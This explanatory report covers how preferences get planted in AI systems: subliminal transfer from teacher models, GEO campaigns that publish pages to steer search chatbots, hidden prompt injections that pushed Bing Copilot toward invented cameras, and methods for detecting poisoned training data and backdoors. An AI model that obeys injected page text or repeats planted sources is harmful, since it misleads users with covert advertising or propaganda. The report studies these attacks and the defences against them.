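| Student's prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested as ChatGPT | Tested with no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen" | 50.4% | 19.9% | 13.1% |
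| "You are ChatGPT" | 1.0% | 97.9% | 13.3% |
| None | 2.6% | 19.1% | 19.9% |

The student showed the preference strongly only when it was told during the test that it was the same assistant as in training. The prompt alone also seems to affect how often the model mentions wolves, so the single baseline of 8.9% is only a rough guide.

Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the model's parameters. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. That may be too dismissive, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose what training method that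 service uses.

A student's answers might also change just because it trained on thousands of number lists. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt. The control student's internal activity barely shifted in the direction associated with each animal, while the other students' activity shifted strongly.

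The effect also largely depends on the teacher and student models sharing an origin. According to *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the transfer fell almost to zero when Cloud and colleagues trained Qwen on data from GPT-4o. If the lists contained a code for "owl" that any model could read, changing the student should have mattered much less.

### One small step from a shared starting point

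Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why origin matters. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, θ₀. The teacher takes one small training step that reduces some loss L, such as a loss that is low when the model names owls. Its parameters become θ₀ + Δ, where

Δ = −ε × (gradient of L at θ₀)

and ε is a small positive number. The student then takes one small step of its own, of size η, to match the teacher's output probabilities on any inputs at all, including requests for numbers. The theorem states that this step cannot make the student worse at the teacher's task, as measured by L. Unless the two models' steps are exactly at right angles, it makes the student better.

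The reason is easiest to see from a formula that Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, derive for a simplified case in which only one part of the model can change. The same algebra applies to all the parameters. To a first approximation,

student's step = η × FΔ

where F is a matrix that describes how strongly the outputs on the chosen inputs respond to each change in the parameters. The student's loss on the teacher's task therefore changes by about

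−(η/ε) × Δ·FΔ.

The quantity Δ·FΔ measures how much the teacher's change alters those outputs. It works like an average of squares, so it can't be negative.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, one that mainly affects talk about animals and one that mainly affects number lists. The teacher's animal parameter has moved by 3 and its number parameter by 1. On number lists, F is 0.1 for the animal parameter and 2 for the number parameter, so the student's first step changes them in the ratio 0.3 to 2. The student mostly copies the number change, but it also moves a little towards the preference for owls. With a step size of 0.1, it has copied 89% of the number change and 10% of the animal change after 10 steps, and practically all of the number change and 63% of the animal change after 100.

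The theorem covers much less than the experiments. It assumes a single small step and a student with access to the teacher's exact probabilities, and it doesn't give the size of the improvement. It also assumes that training changed the teacher's parameters, whereas the teacher that favoured owls was only given an instruction. And it describes plain gradient descent, which failed to pass on a preference when Blank and colleagues tried it on language models. They needed Adam, a common training method that adjusts the step size for each parameter. Other researchers have reported success with carefully tuned gradient descent, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce it.

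Chen and colleagues studied students trained only on the teacher's text. Each number in that text is a single random draw from the teacher's probabilities, so the data contain noise. In the two-parameter model, this noise would eventually cause an error about 4.5 times as large in the animal parameter as in the number parameter, because number lists give little information about animals. In their experiments, a student trained on the full probabilities recovered the teacher's hidden change almost exactly from a few hundred lists. A student trained only on the text did much worse, even with tens of thousands of lists. Adding new lists reduces the noise, but training longer on the same lists does not.

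### Three explanations

The theorem doesn't explain how a language model links owls to numbers. Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed that particular tokens are linked. If a model can't make "owl" more likely without also making, say, "087" more likely, a teacher that prefers owls will write 087 too often, and a student that learns to write it will also become more likely to say "owl". According to Blank and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues removed the linked numbers and the transfer continued, so these links can't be the whole explanation. The transfer depended instead on the places in the lists where teachers with different favourite animals would have chosen different next tokens.

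Linked tokens may still contribute. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that they play a causal but not dominant part in the number experiment. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) points out that "linked" is a vague word. Two tokens may become likely together, or have similar representations in the model's output layer, without either controlling the other.

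Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a more general explanation called log-linearity. They assume that

log P(answer | request, instruction) ≈ φ(instruction) · ψ(request, answer)

where φ and ψ each turn text into a list of roughly 10,000 numbers, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. The instruction to love owls then corresponds to a direction, and every training example leans slightly towards or away from it. An owl-loving teacher tends to write examples that lean towards it, even when they contain only numbers.

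These slight leanings add up. Suppose each list leans towards owls by 0.01 on average, with random variation of about 1. Over 100 lists, the lean totals 1 and the variation about 10, so the result is mostly chance. Over a million lists, the lean totals 10,000 and the variation only about 1,000.

If this is right, ordinary datasets should contain subsets with hidden effects, and no special teacher should be necessary. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) describes a test of this on a public preference dataset. The team kept the tenth of the pairs that best fitted a chosen instruction, then removed any directly related to it. Depending on the instruction, models trained on the remaining pairs brought up a particular animal (one answer about household budgeting warned of "the elephant in the bushes"), answered in a language absent from the data, or took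 on the persona of a despotic ruler.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* also found that such subsets can affect models from other families. Log-linearity accounts for this by assuming that different models represent requests and answers in similar ways. Syla and Li (2026) state this assumption as a working hypothesis in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. But it is then unclear why number lists generated by an owl-loving model usually fail to affect models from other families. Perhaps different models represent the ordinary language in preference data much more similarly than they represent number sequences.

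Blank and colleagues examined the models' internal activity. They argue that the instruction to love an animal acts much like a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour in a particular way when added to its internal activity. They also argue that the student learns a similar vector because this helps it predict the numbers the teacher produces.

When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept the instruction, the resulting numbers passed on almost none of the preference. Adding the vector to a teacher without the instruction produced numbers that did pass it on. Adding the student's learned vector to an untrained model made that model favour the animal, and cancelling it in the student removed more than half of the effect.

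This explanation also predicts which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, Qwen's students generally picked up preferences for those that a steering vector could make Qwen favour (a correlation of 0.75). Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model's stated preferences, and training on numbers failed to pass on a preference for any of the four. Steering vectors would also explain the failures to transfer preferences between model families, because part of a vector's effect is specific to one model. OLMo, another open model, became worse at predicting a Qwen teacher's numbers when steered with an OLMo vector for the same preference.

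The evidence for steering vectors is the most direct of the three, because the researchers added and removed the proposed cause. It is incomplete because part of the preference remained in the student, and nearly all the tests used LoRA and teachers that were given an instruction. It is also compatible with log-linearity, which mainly describes the model's output probabilities, not its internal workings.

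### Preferences in data that models write

Developers often fine-tune a model on text generated by another model, as OpenAI does with its earlier models' output. The model that generated the text may have preferences that nobody intended, such as the brand preferences that Parikh found, and the model trained on that text could acquire them.

A student model probably picks up a teacher model's preference more often from open recommendations than through hidden transfer. If a teacher writes 50,000 answers and 50 of them recommend the same printer, the student's training data contains about as many one-sided examples as Yan and colleagues needed to change a model's attitude to Biden. These recommendations are ordinary favour unless the teacher's developer secretly asked for them, but the student may learn the preference just as well either way.

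The theorem also suggests that a student trained on unrelated data can learn only how the teacher differs from the starting point they share. If both learned to prefer Firefox in pre-training, there is nothing to transfer. The risk comes from preferences the teacher acquired later, from an instruction or further training. Kim and Choi's experiments with invented words and numbers showed that a judge can pass on such preferences too.

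Using a teacher model from a different family than the student offers some protection when the training data are numbers, but less when they are ordinary prose. Draganov and colleagues removed references to the subject from the teacher's written answers and found that a preference for the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan or Catholicism could still pass to a student from another family. Models trained on clean answers showed almost no such preference.

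A dataset can still be harmful even if a student model trained on it doesn't pick up the teacher's preference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* shows that a teacher's instruction can leave a recoverable trace in data that has no effect on a student trained in the usual way. When the researchers changed how the student trained, for instance by adjusting only the part that represents input words, the preference appeared. A developer who tests a dataset on one model with one training method therefore learns little about how it will affect other models or work with other methods.

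A useful provenance record would include the model that wrote each example, the base model it was trained from and the instructions it was given. The developer could also check what the teacher model recommends before using its data. These precautions would help against accidental favouritism and careless attackers, but someone planting a preference could falsify the record. It is harder to tell whether filters can catch such data, or to find a hidden loyalty to a person or state in a finished model.

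In all these experiments, researchers planted the preference themselves or selected data to produce it. The results show what can happen under those conditions, but they don't measure how often anyone does this for gain. In the number experiments, the teacher model generated every example the student trained on, which is far more control than most outsiders would have.

Hidden transfer would also help some sellers more than others. If Blank and colleagues are right, it works only for things the model already represents well, so a new printer maker could make little use of it. That company would do better with examples that name it, which are much easier to detect.

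## Web pages written to steer chatbots that search

If a chatbot searches the web, a company that nobody has written about yet can get into the chatbot's answers just by publishing pages that the search will find. The company doesn't have to influence the chatbot's training.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which printer to buy for a home office. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) outlines how a chatbot that searches the web usually handles such a question. The chatbot's software first turns the question into search queries, such as "best home printer 2026", and a search engine returns a list of pages. A program called a *reranker* then scores the pages for relevance and credibility, and the software adds text from the highest-scoring pages to the model's input. The model writes an answer from this text and links to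 some of the pages.

A planted page can fail at any of these steps. The search may miss it, the reranker may give it a low score, or the model may link to it without using anything on it.

Such pages change the answer without changing the model, so a page affects only conversations in which the software fetches it. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that chatbots cite pages when they search, but can also name brands that the model learned about in training. A famous printer maker may therefore appear in an answer even if no fetched page mentions it, while an unknown one depends on the search.

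Planted pages work fastest in a *data void*, a subject with little or no reliable material on the web. Suppose the software passes ten pages to the model, and Ostrel has planted three pages about its new Q7 printer. If someone asks whether the Q7 is any good and nobody else has written about it, the model may receive only Ostrel's pages. If someone asks which home printer is best, perhaps 5,000 other pages could fill the ten places. If every page were equally likely to be chosen, the probability of including at least one of Ostrel's would be about 0.6%.

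### Hot dogs, an eye disease and a wristband

In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page for his own website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a championship that doesn't exist. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his account, in which Google's Gemini, the AI summaries in Google Search and ChatGPT were all repeating the ranking less than 24 hours later, but Claude didn't repeat it. Some answers noted that the page might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it wasn't satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to treat it more seriously.

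Despite Schneier's title, this was almost certainly retrieval, since developers don't retrain their models overnight. There was also almost nothing else online about the subject. The same was true of an eye disease that a researcher invented in 2024 and described in two papers under a false name. One of the papers stated that it was entirely made up. The Indian news site ThePrint reports that within weeks Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT were treating the disease as real, and Perplexity gave its prevalence.

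These cases show how quickly a chatbot can pick up a false claim, but they are weak evidence about products with many competitors. In a closer example, ChatGPT recommended an invented deodorant brand over real ones, according to Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026). This single case doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

China's annual consumer-rights broadcast on 15 March 2026 showed companies paying for this kind of influence. In its best-known example, a company entered details of a nonexistent smart wristband into a GEO system, which wrote several promotional articles and posted them online. When users then asked for health wristbands, some chatbots included it in their recommendations, according to 北京青年报.

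The newspaper also describes a little-known liquor brand that paid for articles on small websites. The articles gave it the highest overall score of any Chinese liquor, above Moutai and Wuliangye, and several chatbots then listed it among the country's ten best. Many web pages cover Chinese liquor, so a data void can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps few other pages offered a ready-made ranking.

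### The trade behind the answers

Reporters from 北京青年报 looked into the trade again in June and found that it had never stopped and that the broadcast had made it better known. Vendors had mostly just changed their wording. They now sold "source management" or promised to make models' knowledge of a brand more accurate, rather than offering to influence a model's answers.

Wang Dingtao, who follows the business for a trade alliance in Beijing, described a typical job to the newspaper. The vendor and client choose the chatbots to target and identify questions buyers are likely to ask. The vendor writes and places the articles, then asks the chatbots the questions again. If the brand was missing before and now appears with the intended description, the vendor has basically delivered. Many clients are small brands that can't afford to advertise on large platforms. Makers of health devices and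 cosmetics are also keen, because their margins are high and industry standards are still loose.

Asking a chatbot the same questions before and after the vendor's work is a crude version of comparing a poisoned model with a clean baseline. But chatbots' answers vary from day to day, and the vendor chooses the questions, so one good answer may be due to chance rather than the work the client paid for.

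A vendor's employee told the newspaper that the articles go to paid news sites and to accounts on large web portals. The news sites cost more, but models give established media more weight. The portal accounts accept material that the news sites would reject.

In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped one network of such accounts. They invented a company, ordered two articles about it from a commercial vendor, and noted which accounts published them. They then listed the other clients these accounts promoted and searched for more accounts promoting those clients. They counted an account as part of the network if it showed signs of coordination, such as copying titles or posting about the same client on the same day as several others.

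The search found 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms. The researchers analysed 1,985 of them, which had published 466,357 articles that looked like paid promotion. That total is an estimate because most of the titles don't name a known client, so software had to classify them. A human checker agreed with the classification for 89% of a small sample.

Almost all the articles for lesser-known clients promoted ordinary goods and services. Many of the accounts present themselves as news outlets or experts, but their median follower count on Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles, was 9. So few people read the articles that chatbots were probably the main audience. Product rankings rose from 16% of the main Bilibili accounts' promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025.

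Tang and colleagues then asked nine Chinese and American chatbots the kinds of questions the articles were written to answer. Between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages that the researchers could open came from the network. The lower figure includes only pages by accounts already known to belong to the network. The higher figure includes every page that names the client, some of which are surely genuine.

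In a second set of questions, eight of the chatbots named the network's clients in 52% of answers, compared with 68% for the leading brand in each category. The clients' rate seems high for niche brands, but we can't tell how often the chatbots would have named them without the campaigns, because nobody had asked the same questions before the campaigns began.

The clearest evidence comes from Baidu's chatbot Wenxin. When the researchers asked it to rank makers of road bikes, two of its three answers described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". The "king" was a client of the network, and the network's accounts had published 1,185 articles naming that brand. Of the 98 references behind Wenxin's answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles, so the articles very likely influenced the answers.

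GEO can also be very cheap. Liu and colleagues paid a vendor $14 to promote a fictitious medical imaging technique. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had published 13 posts on five Chinese sites. An hour later, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated made-up details from it. However, the posts had no competition from other pages about the technique, and $14 would probably buy much less in an established market such as printers.

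### Why some planted topics fail

Liu and colleagues also ran a larger experiment in April 2026 without a vendor. They wrote about an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on a subject that people already discussed widely. For each topic they published one article on each of nine sites that chatbots often cited, then questioned ten chatbots every day for a week:

| Planted topic | Chatbots that cited it | Answers citing a planted article | Answers repeating a planted detail |
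|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

(The percentages leave out chatbots that never cited the topic, and count the others only from the day they first did. Across all the answers collected that week, 17.5% cited a planted article.)

Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reported that four tools had cited the concept and that the other topics mostly failed. Those four were the English-language tools (ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity), but four Chinese chatbots also cited it. The other topics did do badly on the English-language tools, where only Perplexity cited the opinion and none cited the product.

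The opinion probably failed because the web was already full of other people's opinions on the subject. It is more surprising that the product failed, since nobody else had written about it. But the questions were about what would suit a particular situation, how the options compared and whether to buy. Pages about real products can answer much of that, so inventing a product doesn't create a data void for every question a buyer might ask.

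This explanation is plausible but unproven. The three topics differed in several ways at once, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and the experiment included only one topic of each kind. The chatbots also behaved very differently. Alibaba's Qwen never cited the concept but cited both other topics, and DeepSeek cited nothing.

The researchers planted three posts on each of ten more invented topics, including products, places and foods, and nine of the topics got into the answers of at least one chatbot. A typical topic reached five of the ten chatbots. About 32% of all answers cited a planted post, and 29% repeated a planted detail. Planting appears fairly reliable when the subject is new and much less reliable when other pages already cover it.

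The choice of site matters as much as the subject. Liu and colleagues wrote five pairs of matching articles and put one of each pair on a site that chatbots often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. In every pair, the article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first. On the best of the other sites, it took 20 posts to get any result, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog had no effect within a week.

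In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 56 invented claims. They published a single page about each and asked three chatbots about it in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. The page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, as a source, a link or an uncredited detail. The results depended heavily on the website:

| Website | Gemini | ChatGPT | Perplexity's Sonar Pro |
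|---|---|---|---|
| More than six years old | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New, submitted to Google by hand | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New, left for search engines to find | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each row covers a different set of claims, so the small difference between ChatGPT's first two results means little. The zeros are more convincing because they come from 135 answers. These results may also help explain why Germain needed only one page, if search engines had already indexed his website, while Liu and colleagues' 40 blog posts had no effect.

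Features that GEO advisers recommend, such as statistics and an early summary, had no clear effect on whether a page appeared. Since only ten of the pages lacked them, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

Users could do little to protect themselves. Asking a sceptical question barely reduced the chance that the planted page would appear, although it did make a warning more likely. Only 27% of answers that used or cited the page expressed any doubt. When the question was sceptical, 54% of such answers from ChatGPT and 29% from Gemini did.

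Every question in this experiment mentioned the invented term or claim, so the results apply only to users who have already heard of it. Guerra and colleagues give the example of someone who praises a fake supplement in a parents' forum and urges people to look it up. An ordinary advertisement could also prompt people to ask. Someone who sees one for the Ostrel Q7 may ask a chatbot whether it is any good, which is the kind of question planted pages are most likely to influence.

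Removing the pages doesn't immediately end their influence. Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles on the eleventh day of the main experiment. Citations fell, but Doubao was still citing the deleted articles on the invented concept four days later. The software had probably kept copies or an old index.

### Getting chosen over rivals

Even if a seller's page reaches the model, the model may choose another product in its input. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) studied this final choice in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*. They built web pages for invented cameras and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between these and real cameras from brands such as Nikon. Some pages contained a *prompt injection*, text that gives the model instructions although the software fetched the page only for information. They made this text too small and faint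 for human visitors to see.

Copilot recommended the invented camera 34.0% of the time without the injection and 59.4% with it, while the rate for the real camera didn't change from 57.9%. When both cameras were invented, the injection also made Copilot recommend the rival less often. Copilot had recommended both cameras every time before the injection, but afterwards it recommended the attacker's camera 2.5 times as often as the rival.

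The researchers also put an injection on an unrelated third party's page to promote an invented newspaper and suppress other news sources. It worked at most 25% of the time in Bing, compared with at least 95% for injections on the promoted page itself. But in 80% of the successful cases, the answer didn't mention the page that held the injection, so the newspaper's owner could plausibly have denied knowing about it.

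If every seller did this, they could all end up worse off, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Nestaas and colleagues tested four competing products and varied how many of their pages contained attacks. A seller always gained by attacking, whatever the others did, but when all four attacked, the chatbots recommended every product less often than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, accessed through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything once several pages contained attacks.

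These experiments used models from early 2024 and told the chatbot which website to search, because the new pages would never have ranked highly on their own. They therefore show what happens once the chatbot has retrieved the page. Hidden instructions are also relatively easy to look for, since a legitimate page has little reason to hide text from readers.

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, invented 80 brands and published six versions of a product for each, with identical specifications and almost identical prices. One version had a plain description and plain reviews. The researchers rewrote the text of the other five, using a different generative engine optimisation (GEO) method for each. They then gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the links and asked for a ranking.

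If wording made no difference, each version would come first about 17% of the time. The version rewritten with CORE, the most effective method, came first 66% to 76% of the time, depending on the chatbot. ChatGPT put CORE's version first for 74% of brands with the links in one order and 94% with the order reversed. Claude, which received the same text directly instead of links, ranked CORE's version last on average.

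There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. CORE had adjusted its text in response to earlier rankings from ChatGPT, which makes the test demanding, although a patient seller could do the same. More importantly, all five methods rewrote the customer reviews as well as the seller's description, and a real shop that did this would be faking reviews. The experiment shows that wording can decide a close contest, but not how much a seller could gain by honestly improving its own description.

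*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research since 2023, reports low confidence that honest generative engine optimization (GEO) makes a company easier to find across several chatbots over the long term. It finds that general tricks transfer poorly from one setting to another and that competition can erode their benefit.

### The Pravda network

Governments and their supporters have similar reasons to publish pages for chatbots. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit in which leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network. Many people took this as evidence that flooding the web with articles could change chatbots' answers.

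Alyukov and colleagues later found far fewer repetitions in a study for the *Harvard Misinformation Review*. They argued that chatbots cited Kremlin-linked sites because little else was available, not because of the sheer number of articles.

Such audits can produce different rates even if the chatbots behave identically, because the rate depends heavily on the questions. Suppose a network promotes 20 false claims. Reliable outlets have debunked 15 of them and ignored the other five. A chatbot repeats the debunked claims 4% of the time and the ignored ones 60% of the time. The rate would be 60% in an audit of the five ignored claims and 18% in an audit of all 20. If someone asked 100 general questions about the war in Ukraine, and only five touched on the ignored claims, the rate could be as low as 3%.

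All three figures would be correct, but they measure different things. The first measures how vulnerable the chatbot is where coverage is thinnest, while the last is closer to what an ordinary user would experience. An audit's result also depends on whether the auditors count cases where the chatbot repeats a claim with a warning, or links to a site whose claims it rejects.

Testing only a few claims adds more uncertainty. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, some claims got into answers much more easily than others. Differences between individual claims accounted for about 37% of the variation that remained after allowing for the website, the type of claim and the other factors they measured. An auditor who picked a dozen claims could get a high or low rate by chance, even with hundreds of answers for each claim.

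The 2026 tests mostly support the explanation based on gaps. Guerra and colleagues' page about the Epstein files, which the press had covered heavily, appeared in only 11% of answers. Claims tied to other recent events did best, perhaps because few outlets had yet written about the details. Questions that assumed a conspiracy did worst, so an audit that used only obviously loaded questions could underestimate the problem.

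However, gaps and flooding aren't really alternatives. A network that publishes on thousands of subjects is more likely to fill gaps that nobody else has noticed. More articles may also help within a gap. Liu and colleagues published between one and 20 articles about each of six invented topics, and citations rose from 24 for the topic with one article to 128 for the topic with 20. (The topics differed, so the number of articles may not explain the whole increase.)

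A more recent campaign seems to have relied on volume. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* cites a *Guardian* report about a fake American think tank with Israeli funding. Its website published more than half a million words in nine days, including 73 reports in two days, none with a named author. The advertising firm that built it received nearly a million dollars through subcontracts from the Israeli government. The column gives no measurement of how chatbots' answers changed, so the campaign's effect is unclear.

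### Where marketing ends

The Chinese product rankings are planted favour by the definition used so far, because vendors publish them through accounts that pose as independent. Hidden instructions are also easy to classify, but a company editing its own website to suit chatbots is a much harder case.

Nestaas and colleagues found that models favour pages whose wording matches the user's request. If someone asks for the best and cheapest smartphones, a chatbot is likely to favour a page that says it sells "the best and cheapest smartphones", even if the claim is false. But search engines have long encouraged companies to use their customers' words, so a chatbot's operator would often have to check whether the claim is true to tell manipulation from good writing.

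Chinese law puts more weight on disclosure. The Advertising Law requires advertisements to be recognisable as advertisements, and a 2024 guide applies this rule to unlabelled online content that promotes goods, according to Tang and colleagues. The rule would cover most of the network's articles, even if they were accurate. The American ban on review sites that falsely present themselves as independent might also cover some rankings of this kind.

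A chatbot may use an article labelled as paid without telling the reader that anyone paid for it, so labels can get lost in retrieval, as they can in training data. Several companies also share responsibility for the answer. 北京青年报 describes how the brand can blame the vendor, the vendor can say it only optimised some content, and the platform can say it only collected what was on the web.

### What regulators and companies have changed

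After the March broadcast, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, began a campaign against the misuse of AI. One of its bulletins called malicious marketing through GEO a form of AI data poisoning. Tang and colleagues point out that the authorities have acted against individual vendors and articles but haven't described the networks that produce them. Evidence is also hard to preserve, because an answer that is biased today may be normal tomorrow.

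DeepSeek's most trusted sources include companies' registered websites, government websites and central media, according to Zhang Dezhi of the China Advertising Association. Local and trade media with a news licence come next, and accounts without a licence count as high-risk. This ranking should make networks of Bilibili accounts with nine followers less effective. It would do less to stop vendors from placing articles on licensed news sites, and it favours governments' own claims.

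The evidence on whether it works is mixed. DeepSeek was the only chatbot that cited nothing in Liu and colleagues' main experiment. But Tang and colleagues found that all nine chatbots they tested, including DeepSeek, cited articles from the network. Chinese journalists and academics have called for an official list of approved sources. News organisations would benefit from such a list, and an executive at the state-owned People's Daily Online told Beijing Youth Daily that the scandal was good news for the media.

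Some chatbot companies also own the sites where vendors post. Liu and colleagues found that 24% of Wenxin's citations went to sites owned by Baidu, nearly 14 times the share those sites received from other chatbots. Similarly, 26% of Doubao's citations went to sites owned by ByteDance. These companies are unusually well placed to act because they can examine both the accounts that publish an article and the answers that cite it. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) calls for governance to focus on concentration as well as disclosure.

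After Nestaas and colleagues reported their findings in March 2024, Microsoft acknowledged the findings and added protections to Bing. These protections presumably target hidden instructions, and it's unclear how well they would work against a hundred fluent articles that praise the same printer.

Liu and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that chatbots could limit how many citations come from any one site, give less weight to new posts on sites where anyone can post, and look for groups of similar posts published at the same time. Limiting citations per site could make answers worse on specialised subjects that only a few sites cover, and giving less weight to new posts would also hurt honest new companies. Tang and colleagues conclude that checking the text alone isn't enough and that defenders need to examine accounts and platforms.

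Data voids may call for a simpler remedy. Lian Yunbo, an engineer, says chatbots shouldn't give firm conclusions from a single source on medical, financial or major purchasing decisions. A chatbot that said it had found only one page about the Ostrel Q7, written by the manufacturer, would warn the user where planted pages work best. But Lian also warns of "synthetic consensus", in which many apparently separate pages repeat material from one origin. A seller could get around the single-source rule by posting the same praise on five sites.

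## Finding planted favour in a dataset

Before training, a developer can compare all the documents in a dataset, while a chatbot that searches the web works from a handful of pages. Suppose a dataset contains a million documents, 5,000 of them about home printers, and Ostrel has planted 250 of those. Each planted document may look like ordinary praise, so most detection methods rely on something unusual about the planted documents as a group.

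### Counting mentions and praise

The simplest method is to count how many documents mention each brand and compare the result with a *reference corpus*, such as a crawl from two years earlier. If about 100 documents should mention Ostrel, judging by the reference corpus, and 350 do, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because random variation would typically be about 10. An extra 250 documents would be much harder to detect for a famous brand. If 20,000 documents already mention it, random variation is about 140, and the extra 250 raise the total by little more than 1%.

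A developer can also measure how favourably documents describe each brand, using a classifier that labels text as positive or negative. If 40 of the 100 honest documents praise Ostrel and all the planted ones do, the share that praise it rises from 40% to 83%. The share could also rise because Ostrel's printers got better, so the rise is a reason to read the documents but doesn't prove that anyone planted them.

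Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, showed that such counts are feasible for very large corpora. They analysed ten corpora, totalling more than 35 terabytes, using a machine with 224 processors and a separate search index. They also measured the sentiment of text mentioning particular demographic groups, and a developer could do the same for brands.

Even a search for a brand's name can return false matches. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), which counts brands in chatbots' answers, at first found the accounting firm EY in 2,912 of them. The software had matched the letters "ey" in words such as "they" and "key". With stricter matching rules, the count fell to 437.

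Counts also miss preferences that a model learns from text about other things. Parikh examined 260,000 preference pairs of the kind that shifted models' brand choices and found only three in which the preferred answer to a request for advice named the brand the models usually picked.

### Copies and bursts

Someone who plants 250 documents may reuse the same text. Software can find exact copies by hashing each document and looking for repeated hashes, but most copies were not planted. Elazar and colleagues found that about half of the documents in RedPajama, a public training corpus, were duplicates. The most common ones came from citation templates.

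Hashes miss copies with even one word changed, so developers also look for near-duplicates. They can cut each document into overlapping runs of five words and calculate what share of the distinct runs two documents have in common. A 100-word review contains 96 such runs. Changing one word in the middle breaks five of them, so the original and the altered copy share 91 of 101 distinct runs, or 90%. Two independent reviews would share almost none, but the same is true of 250 reviews that a language model had written from scratch, so this method mainly catches careless sellers.

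Document lengths can reveal templates too. C4, another public corpus, contains no exact duplicates, but Elazar and colleagues noticed that some lengths were much more common than neighbouring ones. Many documents of those lengths contained the same keywords in different orders, probably to rank higher in search engines. Unusually common lengths can also have innocent causes. Nearly 1% of the documents in The Pile had exactly 8,194 characters because someone had cut a collection of maths problems to that length.

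Dates and sources are harder for a seller to disguise than wording. If about two documents a week normally mention Ostrel, and 250 appear within three weeks on sites that had never discussed printers, the developer should look more closely. A product launch also causes a burst, so the developer can compare Ostrel's burst with those of its rivals and check whether the same accounts promote unrelated clients. The date a crawler copied a page is a poor guide to when the page was published, because it may have been online for years.

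### Outlier tests inside a model

A model converts each example into a long list of numbers, called the example's *internal representation*. Examples that the model treats as similar get similar lists. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) reasoned in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that a model trained on poisoned data would learn to rely on whatever the poisoned examples have in common. This should shift those examples' representations in the same direction.

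To find them, the software computes the average representation of all the examples in a category and the direction v in which the examples vary most. It then gives each example x a score:

outlier score = ((representation of x − average representation) · v)²

The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model. To choose how many to remove, the developer estimates how many examples are poisoned and removes 1.5 times that number to be safe. If the estimate is 250 and is correct, the developer removes 375 examples, at least 125 of which are clean.

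Tran and colleagues tested this on small photographs in ten categories. They planted backdoors by putting a small mark on photographs from one category and adding them to another under that category's label. When they added 500 of these images to 5,000 real ones, the method left at most seven of the planted images. With 250, it left between 0 and 57. After retraining, the backdoors practically stopped working.

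The method works well only if the two groups are far enough apart. Tran and colleagues proved that it can separate them if

(distance between the groups' averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where σ limits how widely either group varies in any direction and ε is the poison rate. Among the 5,000 printer documents, ε is 5%, so a distance of 11σ is enough. In the whole corpus, ε is 0.025% and the distance has to be 155σ. This is a guarantee rather than a minimum, so the method may work with a smaller gap, but it shows why searching one subject at a time helps. Searching too narrowly can backfire. Among the 350 documents that mention Ostrel, the planted ones are the majority, and the honest ones would look like the outliers.

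The method also depends on how differently the model represents poisoned and clean data. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images had correct labels and no visible mark. Each test included 100 of them among 800 images, and the method was set to flag 135. It found none of the poisoned images in most tests and almost half of them in one. Praise for Ostrel is more like these images than like the mislabelled photographs, because it is normal text on the right subject.

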